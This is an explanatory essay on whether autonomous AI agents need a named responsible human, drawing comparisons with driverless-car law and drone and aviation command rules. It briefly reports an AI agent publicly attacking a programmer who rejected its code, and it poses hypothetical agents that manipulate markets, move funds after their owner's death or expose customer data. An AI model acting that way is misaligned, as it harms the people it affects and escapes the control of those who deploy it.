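# Must every autonomous AI agent have a designated responsible human?

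## What would it mean for every AI agent to have a responsible human?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, without a human approving each step. As agents take on more work, some lawyers, ethicists and policy writers have proposed that each one should have a designated responsible human: a natural person (the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company) named in advance to answer for that agent. Others would accept a company in the role, and a few would let the agent itself answer. People in this debate most often compare agents to cars, aircraft and ships, because each is a machine that can hurt strangers and the law has long required an identifiable person to answer for it: a driver, a pilot in command or a ship's master.

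There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies three legally relevant features. An agent runs with little or no human involvement between instruction and result, breaks a goal into steps and chooses how to carry them out, and uses tools to change something in the world. A chatbot that drafts an email for a person to send lacks the third. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) notes that engineers use it for a system that needs no prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. Only the engineers' sense fits current AI agents, and it doesn't settle who is to blame when one goes wrong.

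### Control, accountability and liability

*Autonomous Customer Support Agent* is one of several invented scenarios that accompany an online policy proposal, the *API Liability Framework*. In it, Alice, who owns an online shop, connects an AI agent to the billing system so that it can settle complaints. A customer, Bob, writes in about a late parcel. The agent classifies him as eligible for a refund but mistakenly charges his card $5,000. No employee approves the charge or sees it go through.

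Control is the ability to change the outcome. Nobody at the shop had any at the moment of the charge. Alice had a lot of control earlier, when she gave the agent the power to charge cards as well as refund them, because she could have limited it to refunds. The company that supplied the agent had control over how reliably it distinguishes a refund from a charge.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to face consequences for it. Bob wants someone to explain why the money left his account, but he finds nobody who made the decision. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Other parties in the scenario have already tried to avoid liability. The supplier's terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the shop does with the agent, and the payment processor relies on Alice's assurance that her charges are authorized.

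So an engineer at the supplier may have had the most control, a customer-service manager may have to explain what happened, and the shop may have to pay. A rule that settles one of these can leave the other two unsettled. Bob's position is probably better than the scenario suggests, since he knows which shop charged him and the shop can refund the $5,000 without naming any employee. Naming a responsible individual would establish who should have kept the agent away from the charging function, which matters more to the next customer than to Bob.

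### Three strengths of the proposal

The most demanding version would make a named natural person punishable for whatever the agent does. The *API Liability Framework* comes close to this. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and online agents do much of their work through APIs. The framework would map every such request to "a specific, liable human being", who might be the developer, the operator who configured the agent or the executive who authorized its use. Each request would carry a signed header, a short piece of data that identifies this person, so that an investigator could trace the request to them. The person would not approve each action in advance. The framework does not specify the penalties, though its effect would depend heavily on them.

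The case for the rule rests on deterrence. Alice's company would have to name a "Responsible Individual" for billing, say the head of customer success, and the drafters expect that person to take the charging power away from the agent. The agent would then recommend a refund, and Bob or a clerk would issue it. *Infrastructure Management Agents* makes the same argument with an agent that rewrites a company's firewall rules and exposes customer data. A director with personal responsibility for such changes would have insisted on human approval first. The drafters present this as accountability without any loss of autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. Alice wanted the agent in order to cut costs and answer customers faster, and under the rule it can no longer pay a refund by itself. That may well be justified where money or security is at stake, but it leaves the agent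 able only to advise.

*Trading and Procurement Agents* describes a hypothetical agent that places and cancels large orders too quickly for anyone to approve them, until its conduct resembles market manipulation. The head of trading would answer for the agent's overall behavior and for particular trades that cause harm, even though nobody had reviewed them. The drafters expect this to lead to limits on strategy, monitoring thresholds and kill switches. The rule would also apply after the death of an agent's owner. In *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*, a founder's agent starts moving funds and publishing documents a week after she dies. The rule would force it into a safe state unless a living executor, trustee or company officer had taken responsibility. All of this is the drafters' prediction of what worried managers would do, not evidence that they would do it.

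A law can punish an AI's acts severely without requiring a human being to bear the punishment. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would treat an AI system's acts as the deployer's own, in both criminal and civil law, and would look for criminal intent in the AI where no person had any. But the deployer is usually a company, and the post predicts that the usual penalty would be a fine. One commenter objected that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the stitches, but that treating the owner as if he had done the biting would be "frankly deranged". Another predicted that individuals would form a company to absorb the criminal risk. The dog objection has more force when the liable party is a natural person, who can go to prison, than when it is a company, and the strongest version of the proposal requires a natural person.

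A milder version requires a named human whom others can reach and who can stop the agent. Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care physician and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposed it in March 2026, after an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in Undark, he calls this person the "human-of-record". The scheme starts with an "authority envelope", which states what the agent may do, to whom, with what data and under what constraints. It would have to specify which kinds of message the agent may send, to which recipients and for what purpose, rather than just allow it to "use email". For Alice's agent, the envelope might allow refunds up to the price of the order, forbid charges, and send everything else to a clerk. The human-of-record authorizes the envelope publicly, under their own name, and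 remains answerable even if the agent becomes capable of acting outside it. They also have an absolute right to pause or disable the agent without penalty from their institution, and each of the agent's actions can be traced back to them.

Schiavi draws on medicine to argue that the responsible party should be a human being. Clinicians who make a justified choice among bad options often carry a lasting sense of responsibility for it, which medical ethicists call moral residue. An agent can generate an apology, but it cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage, and Schiavi fears that treating it as a person would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the bot for what they started. This is a good argument against blaming software, but it less clearly rules out companies, which also feel no residue but can pay damages, lose a license and change how they work. Whether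 the role needs a human being depends on whether answering for an act involves more than these things.

Schiavi gives the responsible person the power to stop the agent but says little about penalties or compensation. The API framework focuses on personal liability and leaves the power to stop the agent to the person's good sense. That power is also of little use without three things Medsker and Virmani list: information about what the agent proposes and why, enough time to judge it, and a block built into the system, since an agent can ignore a written policy. Some companies may settle for a simpler role, like the agent's owner described by the trade publication SiliconANGLE as "the named person the organization calls at 2 a.m.", who answers for the agent's purpose and boundaries without reviewing every action.

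The weakest version of this requirement is that some identifiable person or company be responsible for each agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this model and an alternative. In the first, any agent that enters into a contract or transaction is registered to a formally identified "human (entity)", who is legally accountable for everything it does. In the second, no designated human is needed because the agent is itself a legal person, which can sue and be sued and holds assets in its own name that a court can seize.

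The first allows flexibility in who is responsible for an agent but makes that person responsible for a broad range of its actions. Hadfield and Koh, a legal scholar and an economist, see this breadth as the problem. People are seldom legally liable for what they could not foresee or avoid. Even strict product liability, which requires no proof of fault, has exceptions for unforeseeable behavior by consumers. A principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, is ordinarily liable only for acts within the authority that the agent had or appeared to have. But people are giving AI agents increasingly general instructions. Someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have no reliable way to limit how it does so.

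*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) uses business registration to support accepting a company as the responsible party. A firm that registers in a US state gives an address and a contact for legal papers, so anyone with a claim can sue without tracking down the shareholders. An AI agent could have the same kind of public link to "an accountable human or business entity". Shruti Rajagopalan's history of artificial legal persons, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), suggests that naming a company differs less from naming a human than it seems. She argues that for two thousand years, corporations, religious endowments and even rivers with legal status have acted through human officeholders who can be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. On that view, naming a company still leaves a human to be identified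 later.

Legislators and researchers who favor the weak version differ on how visible the link should be. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a US Senate draft on agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, would have the agent's provider register with the Federal Trade Commission. The provider may be any entity, or a user who runs an agent for personal use. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) prefer an identifier that works like a license plate. Strangers could see that a "responsible legal person" exists, and a registry would disclose who it is when necessary. Schiavi's human-of-record is public from the start.

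Not all proposals would cover every agent. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration, and Hadfield and colleagues would ask for identification as the stakes rise, much as a person needs it to open a bank account but not to pay cash. According to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), a Harvard group goes further, sorting AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can answer for them, in a scheme modeled on medieval English animal law. Low-risk systems with no owner, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered, count as "foxes", which people largely tolerated. The group reserves its alarm for "wolves", dangerous systems that nobody controls.

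### Four jobs for one person

A designated person might do four jobs: be found, intervene, be deterred, and pay compensation. These follow fairly directly from what lawyers want responsibility to achieve. The IMDA paper gives accountability, compensation and deterrence as reasons for imposing liability, and weighs them against the wish to encourage innovation. Rajagopalan adds another aim, a way to suspend the activity. The jobs apply equally to a driver, a ship's master or Alice's head of customer success, but one person may not be able to do all four.

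To be found, the responsible person needs a name, an address and a provable connection to the agent. A company can fill this role as well as a human can. Designating someone matters most when no developer or deployer is identifiable, because Rajagopalan finds that all five liability doctrines she tests, from negligence to strict liability, fail in that case.

Intervening requires more, because someone has to learn of the trouble, understand it and have a working means of stopping it before the harm is complete. Bob's charge had cleared before anyone noticed. An institution can do part of this job. Hadfield argues that if everyone who deals with an agent must check its registration, revoking the registration works as an off-switch. Revocation would come too late for Bob, though it could prevent the next charge.

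The threat of punishment deters people by influencing choices they can still make. The head of customer success can remove the charging power before anything happens, so the threat could give them a reason to do so. Where no human foresaw or controlled what the machine did, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, the threat may only persuade people to refuse the role or do without the agent. There is still a case for holding people liable regardless of fault. One reader of the forum post noted that a company that is liable only when it is negligent has a reason not to investigate its models' dangers, because the findings could later be used against it.

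A single responsible human seems least able to meet the duty to pay for harm. A manager could perhaps repay Bob, but could hardly repay the customers of a large enterprise after a data breach. Werbach's highest tier of registration therefore requires a surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee of payment. Identifying the responsible party also doesn't settle who bears the loss. After Senator Mark Warner formally introduced his bill on July 21, 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considered how it would apply to a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The agent's provider would be on the federal register, but the bill does not address how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

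## Who answers for a driverless car under traffic law?

The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic (1949) and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), both United Nations treaties, underlie most of the world's traffic codes. Article 8 of each requires, in almost the same words, that every vehicle have a driver and that drivers be able at all times to control their vehicles or guide their animals. Many countries have joined only one of the treaties. Germany has joined only the 1968 treaty, the United States only the 1949 one, and Britain both.

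The treaties bind states, which pass the duties on to drivers through national law. Vellinga (2019), in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, counted the word "driver" 30 times in the 35 articles of the Geneva text and more than 140 times in the 56 articles of the Vienna text. Drivers must hold a permit, be physically and mentally fit to drive, avoid distraction and check that a turn is safe before making it. If nobody is driving, there is nobody to perform these duties.

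Neither treaty defines driving. The Vienna Convention defines a driver as "any person who drives", and at the 1949 conference the French delegate complained that such a definition defined nothing. National courts have had to be more specific. Under Dutch case law, a person is the driver while they have an immediate influence on the car's speed or direction. A passenger who pulls the handbrake is therefore the driver at that moment, and so is someone who walks beside a moving car and steers through the open window.

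By that test, Vellinga argues, an automated car has no driver. The manufacturer and the programmers did their work before the car reached the road. They are also usually companies, while rules about driving permits and mental fitness make sense only for human beings. The software does decide on the spot, but it is not a person. The US vehicle safety regulator, however, once identified the driver in its own technical standards as "whatever (as opposed to whomever)" does the driving. Vellinga replies that "driver" in a technical standard mostly describes equipment, whereas the driver in the treaties has rights and obligations.

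Governments have not agreed on how road traffic treaties apply to automated cars. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes three readings in *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020). On the strictest, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated cars break the treaties. On a looser reading, a human who can set the destination or tell the car to stop also counts. Other governments hold that the treaties were written without automated driving in mind, so their requirement for a driver does not apply to it. The last two readings both permit driverless cars but differ on who can be blamed. The looser reading could treat a passenger asleep in the back seat as the driver, even though the passenger had no way to prevent a bad turn, while the third leaves no driver to blame.

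### Two amendments to the Vienna Convention

The parties to the 1968 treaty dealt with partial automation first. Cars had begun to keep their lane and brake by themselves, and it was unclear whether drivers using these systems could still control their vehicles. An amendment that took effect in 2016 added Article 8(5bis), on "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven". Such a system counts as compatible with the duty of control if it meets international technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The driver stayed in the car and kept all the other duties. After the crashes of an Uber test car and of Teslas on Autopilot, it became harder to say whether the driver also deserves all the blame.

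Article 34 bis, in force since July 14, 2022, goes further. It provides that the requirement of a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that meets certain conditions. To deem something, in law, is to treat it as true whether or not it is. The article works as follows:

- The system must have "dynamic control" of the vehicle on a sustained basis. This means that it steers, sets the speed, watches the road, responds to other traffic, and plans and signals maneuvers. Choosing the destination is not part of dynamic control, and a driver-assistance system remains under the 2016 rule.
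- The system must be in use. If it is off, the car needs a driver again.
- The system must comply with the technical rules for vehicles that apply in the country, and with that country's own legislation on how such vehicles may operate.
- The effect stops at the border of the country whose rules the system meets.

The article names no one to take the driver's place and doesn't mention the owner, the manufacturer or a remote operator. It doesn't make the software a driver either. The treaty text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, still defines a driver as a "person". The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* describes the change as allowing each country to ensure, in its own way, that a driver's usual duties are still fulfilled. The treaty used to require a person, but it now accepts national rules that may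 or may not make a person responsible.

Driverless vehicles face a stricter limit at the border than human drivers do. A German motorist can drive into France on a German license because the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic provides for countries to recognize each other's permits, but a driverless German truck has no such right. It satisfies the driver requirement in Germany by following German rules, and once in France it must meet French rules or have a human at the wheel. The eight governments that proposed the article justified this limit in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, on the grounds that no country should have to accept automated vehicles, or take action to keep them out, merely because another country allows them.

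The odd wording has a lot to do with the older 1949 convention, which can be amended only with the active consent of two-thirds of its parties. No amendment to it has ever succeeded. The 1968 convention is easier to change, because an amendment passes unless a third of the parties object within a year. The status list for the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) shows 91 parties but records written acceptances of Article 34 bis from only four, and the silence of the rest counted as consent.

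Smith explains that if the parties had exempted automated cars from the 1968 rule, they would have implied that such cars have no driver. The cars would then seem to break the almost identical 1949 rule, which nobody can realistically amend. A country bound by both treaties might have to argue that the same car has a driver under one but not the other. The word "deemed" avoids this problem. Governments that thought driverless cars were illegal can read the article as a change, while those that thought them legal can read it as a confirmation. Britain took the second view and called the amendment "merely clarificatory".

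Smith defends this ambiguity. Some governments feared that an old treaty would delay a useful technology, and others feared that companies would deploy it anyway and weaken the treaty. Neutral wording keeps the parties together and lets them discuss the conditions for safe operation instead of whether automated cars are legal at all. This seems a good defense of the article as diplomacy, but it is less help to someone injured by a driverless car, since the parties agreed without saying who should answer for the car.

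Smith expects the companies behind automated cars to keep supervising them, updating their software and maintaining their data, so in a sense the cars "will be driven by their companies". He suggests a future treaty could address those companies directly. Vellinga prefers a doctrine from Dutch law, *functioneel daderschap*, under which a person or company can count as the offender without physically committing the act, broadly if they had power over the conduct and accepted it.

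The UN has since moved faster on car design than on who answers for a driverless car under traffic law. On June 24, 2026, its forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems meet the required safety standard through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. These are technical rules for vehicles, not traffic law. A separate group is assigned to draft a legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic, and a timetable for the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a session on December 9, 2025. Until governments agree on and ratify that instrument, each country decides for itself who takes over the driver's duties.

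### Where Germany, Britain and California put the duties

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow cars with no driver in approved operating areas. Each car must have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. The supervisor does not drive and need not watch the road continuously. If, for example, a broken-down truck blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops in a safe state and proposes the maneuver, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also switch the car off when its systems signal the need, and contact the passengers if it comes to a halt. The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it at their own expense, must maintain it and make sure that someone does the supervisor's job. The manufacturer must demonstrate to the federal authority that the car is safe.

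Germany's law comes closer than the British or Californian rules to requiring a designated responsible human. Germany passed it a year before Article 34 bis took effect, so it arguably still had a treaty reason to keep a human who could stop the car. The supervisor answers for what they approve, ignore or fail to switch off but, unlike a driver, does not answer for every turn the car makes.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only if the government has authorized it and a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", has taken responsibility for the way it drives. This company is typically the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be of good repute and in good financial standing.

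An individual's duties under the Act depend on whether the car needs a person who can take over. A car might drive itself on a motorway but require such a person at the exit. That person is the "user-in-charge", and they commit no offense through the way the car drives while the system is engaged. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance, and they can lose this immunity if they fail to respond to a demand to take over. A car that can travel without a user-in-charge needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which must detect and deal with problems during the journey. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the courts have had little chance to test it.

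California regulates the manufacturer through a permit. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2026 rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a company to test ordinary driverless cars for at least 50,000 miles and submit a safety case before deploying them. The company must also give local authorities the name, telephone number and address of an authorized representative. For emergencies, it needs a telephone line whose staff answer within 30 seconds, know the car's situation and can immobilize it. Whoever completes a required plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury, vouching for the truth of the document but not for the driving.

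### An empty car makes an illegal turn

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody on board is on its way to collect a passenger, and a police officer sees it make a left turn that a sign prohibits.

In all three places, an officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to deal with. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a driverless Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn, and they had nobody to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company has 72 hours to forward the notice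 to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. In Germany the officer would most naturally contact the technical supervisor, and in Britain the licensed operator.

It is harder to say who pays a fine. The Washington Times (2026) described the Californian notices as citations, but neither the DMV's rules nor the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, which created the notices, attaches a fine. The company may contest a notice, which creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The DMV investigates and decides whether the company must correct anything. If the company can't make a required correction, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a spokesman named Groveman explained that the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

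British law would class the turn as a "traffic infraction" by the vehicle. The regulator could order the responsible company to put things right, impose a financial penalty, or suspend its authorization. German law is the least clear of the three. The driver normally pays the fine for an illegal turn, but this car has no driver. The supervisor would be an obvious candidate for the fine only if they had approved the turn or neglected a warning, and the keeper only if it had failed in its own duties, such as maintenance.

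Nobody is likely to be prosecuted for the turn alone. But if the car kills a cyclist, German prosecutors could charge any supervisor, engineer or manager whose own carelessness contributed to the death with negligent homicide. They could not charge the company, because German criminal law applies only to human beings, though companies can face administrative fines. In Britain, the 2024 Act makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if a death or serious injury follows, and certain individuals in the company can be guilty too. California would rely on its general criminal law, which would usually require proof that a particular person or company was criminally negligent.

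The British offense and the Californian perjury rule both punish people for misleading the authorities about the machine. This personal responsibility is narrower than a driver's but also fairer, since a manager who can't prevent a particular turn can still avoid lying about the tests. The *API Liability Framework*, by contrast, would make one person answer for each action of an online agent.

Suppose the cyclist survives with a broken leg and wants compensation. In Germany the keeper is liable without proof of fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. For a vehicle driving autonomously, the law doubles the usual cap on this liability for death and injury to €10 million. For these vehicles, the keeper must also insure the technical supervisor. In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated car compensates the victim first and can then try to recover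 the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

The Californian cyclist would sue the company, and would generally have to prove negligence or a defect in the car. That could be expensive, since much of the evidence is in the company's own data. The DMV's rules help a little. The car must store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The company must also show in advance that it can pay a court judgment of up to $5 million, an amount set by state law, through insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. In all three places, the cyclist does not have to find a person who caused the turn, which probably helps, because there may not be one.

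### California takes Waymo off the freeways

On November 11, 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to bar the driverless cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, from every freeway in California. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 who were using their cars to hold back traffic. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

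The DMV normally gives a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately limit the fleet's size, area, road types or hours, or require a human in the car. The company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction applies in the meantime and ends when the company satisfies the DMV that it has dealt with the problem.

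If three human drivers had entered the same closure, police would probably have ticketed only those three. The DMV instead treated the mistakes as evidence about the whole fleet, which makes sense because the cars run on much the same software and a fault in one may well be present in the others. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped using freeways in all its markets, including Phoenix and Miami, although the order covered only California. The DMV did not have to work out which employee was to blame, and it acted before anyone was injured.

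The case also shows the limits of this approach. Safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in the state for the second time in 2026, and the DMV acted because the incursions had continued "despite corrective actions and restrictions". The DMV can go further. Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test cars without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper.

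### The four jobs on the road

Traffic law is good at making a responsible party findable. A driverless car has a license plate, and in California it must be able to display or transmit its owner's or operator's details after a crash. The company behind it holds a permit and can't easily disappear, whereas a human driver can flee the scene. A victim who never learns that driver's name may have nobody to sue.

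Victims are compensated at least as well without a designated human. In Germany, Britain and California, they claim from an insurer or a company, so compensation does not depend on an individual's savings. The German and British rules are better for victims than the Californian ones because they do not require proof that the company was careless or the car defective.

Intervention still needs people, and the rules achieve less here. California requires a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message. That is fast enough to keep cars away from a burning building, but an illegal turn takes only a few seconds. The German supervisor mostly deals with cars that have already stopped and sent a request for help, and the supervisor's usefulness depends partly on how many cars they supervise. Neither the California rule nor the German supervisor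 could have prevented the turn in the example. Intervention also doesn't require one person permanently assigned to each car. German law requires a qualified person on duty, and that person can change from day to day.

Deterrence is the hardest to judge. A company that could lose its permit has far more at stake than a motorist who gets a ticket, and it can correct the same mistake in every car. But a single notice in California costs the company nothing directly, and Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the first corrective measures. This doesn't show that threatening an individual would have worked better. Waymo already had strong commercial reasons to keep its cars on the freeways, and a threatened manager might not have known how to fix the software any sooner.

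## Who is in command of an aircraft with no pilot on board?

The pilot in command is responsible for the operation of an aircraft in flight and has final authority over it. That authority is greater than a driver's under traffic law, partly because an aircraft in trouble can't pull over. The role rests on standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets for its member states in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. Annex 2 makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and also gives that person final authority over the aircraft.

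Aviation does not require the commander to be the one steering, so a captain who has handed over to the co-pilot or the autopilot is still responsible for the flight. Under Dutch traffic law, by contrast, the driver is whoever has an immediate influence on the car's speed or direction. The commander's role is therefore easier to extend to machines that steer themselves, at least while the commander can still take over.

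The US version, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. It lets the pilot break any of the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may ask for a written report afterwards. Annex 2 similarly allows departures from its rules when they are absolutely necessary for safety.

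This authority makes the responsibility fair. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 just after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York. An air traffic controller offered the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, runways at two airports. He judged that he could reach neither and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. If the controller could have ordered him to try for a runway, it would have made little sense to hold Sullenberger responsible for the result. Schiavi's human-of-record has a comparable protection, the right to pause an AI agent without penalty. The pilot's power is broader because switching everything off is rarely safe in the air.

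### The executive who controls the money

A captain can refuse to take off with a worn tire but can't hire the mechanics needed to maintain the aircraft. Aviation law therefore requires a second named person at the company. European Union rules call this person the accountable manager, who must have the authority to ensure that the operator can pay for all its activities and carry them out in compliance with the rules. The US equivalent is the accountable executive, who controls the operator's money and staff and is ultimately responsible for its safety performance. That includes its safety management system, the company's procedures for looking for hazards, reducing them and checking whether its measures have worked.

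No one person could make both roles' decisions well. The pilot decides within minutes about one flight, based on what is happening to it, while the executive decides over months about every flight and may never see any of them. If only the pilot were responsible, a company could cut its maintenance budget and blame the crew for what followed. If only the executive were responsible, nobody on the aircraft would have clear authority to refuse a dangerous departure that the company wanted.

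US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also require an airline to list the managers it is required to have, by name and business address, in its manual and to tell the FAA within 10 days when they change. According to an FAA document in the Federal Register, a dispatcher on the ground shares "joint responsibility" with the pilot in command of a scheduled flight. That responsibility mostly covers planning the flight and deciding whether it should leave. So even a conventional airliner has several people who answer for parts of the flight, although only one commands it.

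### The remote pilot in command

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids an aircraft without a pilot to fly over another country without that country's special authorization. It also requires governments to control these flights so that they don't endanger civil aircraft, but it does not say who is in command.

ICAO mostly keeps a pilot in command, but on the ground. Its new standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, Annex 6 Part IV, were due to apply from November 26, 2026. They require a remote pilot in command and require the operator, usually a company, to hold its own certificate. Countries can notify ICAO that their rules differ, so some may not have such rules even after that date. The standards don't cover aircraft designed to fly without any possibility of a pilot intervening.

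The EU's 2019 regulation on drone operations requires operators in its middle risk category to designate a remote pilot for each flight. If the operation is autonomous, meaning that the remote pilot cannot intervene, the operator must instead make sure that responsibilities and tasks are properly allocated during every phase. The operator therefore doesn't have to name someone as pilot who can't affect the flight, and can decide who does what.

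The United States began with rules closer to those for crewed aircraft. Part 107 of its aviation regulations has governed small commercial drones since 2016. The eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* requires that this person be designated "before or during the flight" and makes them directly responsible for it, in almost the same words as section 91.3. The remote pilot must pass a test, must normally keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time, although the FAA can waive the last two limits. MTSU's *Task B. Operating Rules*, a university text for applicants, lists among the test topics the remote pilot's authority, letting someone else handle the controls, and departing from the rules in an emergency. The remote pilot thus has the traditional commander's powers as well as the duties. Zoldi, Hyer and Switzer describe this person as the "central actor" in a system that the FAA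 modeled on crewed aviation, and contrast that system with technology that is close to replacing the human role altogether.

### What the FAA proposes instead

On August 7, 2025, the FAA published a proposal, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The FAA (2025) presents it as a way to allow "safe, routine, and scalable" operations such as parcel delivery, crop spraying and aerial surveys. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (short for "beyond visual line of sight"), the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and would fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground.

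Under the proposal, nobody is the pilot in command. The operator, which may be an individual but will more often be a company, holds the authorization. Lower-risk operations need a permit. Operations made riskier by the drones' size, weight or speed, or by the size of the fleet, need a certificate, which also requires the operator to have a safety management system and a training program. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls this a "corporate responsibility model", in which the organization bears primary responsibility for safety and compliance.

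The company must still appoint people to two posts. The first is the operations supervisor, who is responsible for the overall safety and security of the operation, including whether staff have the right training. According to the FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), every application for a permit or certificate would have to name this person. Pilot Institute, a drone-pilot training company, quotes the proposed definition, which makes the supervisor directly answerable for the safety and security of every drone the company flies, and the "final authority" on both. The FAA has taken this wording from section 91.3, its rule on the pilot in command of a single aircraft, and applied it to a supervisor who would answer for an entire fleet. Under a permit, that fleet could include up to 100 delivery drones or 25 survey drones.

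The second post is the flight coordinator, who under the proposal would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft and intervene if necessary. One coordinator could oversee several drones, but the FAA would judge plans to fly more than one at a time case by case, and each manufacturer's manual would have to state how many of its drones one coordinator can oversee. Autonomy Global (2025), a trade publication, adds that a company could not assign coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage.

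Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot certificate. Coordinators would need five hours' experience with the particular model of drone, gained under supervision, and another five every 12 months to stay current. They could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. The Transportation Security Administration would vet both supervisors and coordinators. These security checks, which may include fingerprints and criminal records, don't show whether someone can manage a failing aircraft. Recreational fliers, limited to one drone, would not need a supervisor.

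The FAA gives its reasons in the proposal's preamble, quoted in part by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). It writes that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". It says the industry now relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, partly because drones "do not carry a responsible person" who could control the flight from inside.

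The last point alone can't justify removing the pilot, because a Part 107 drone has nobody inside it either and the FAA still puts a remote pilot in command of it. The argument from automation is more persuasive. If software keeps the drone stable, follows the route and avoids other aircraft, the person on the ground has few flying decisions left to make, and a flying certificate would test skills that the job hardly uses. There is also a commercial argument, as Commercial UAV News describes one pilot per drone as a "bottleneck" for large delivery networks. If that's true, it's a reason to want fewer pilots, but it doesn't show that flights would be as safe without them.

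Supporters of the change also argue that the old model suits companies badly. An operator writing in DRONELIFE complained that under Part 107, approvals covering a whole company were in one person's name, and that this person carried the liability. The named person may have had little to do with a particular flight, so the FAA knew whom to call but not who was in control. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kuhu Badgi (2026) makes the related argument that company responsibility reflects how corporate drone programs already work.

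### The pilots' objections

The proposal drew 1,025,014 public comments. Pilots' groups were among its strongest critics, and FLYING's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports a wide gap between their views and the drone industry's. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) had opposed several of the ideas when it sat on an FAA advisory committee in 2022. In its formal comments, AOPA (2025) complained that the FAA had put many of that committee's recommendations into the proposal anyway.

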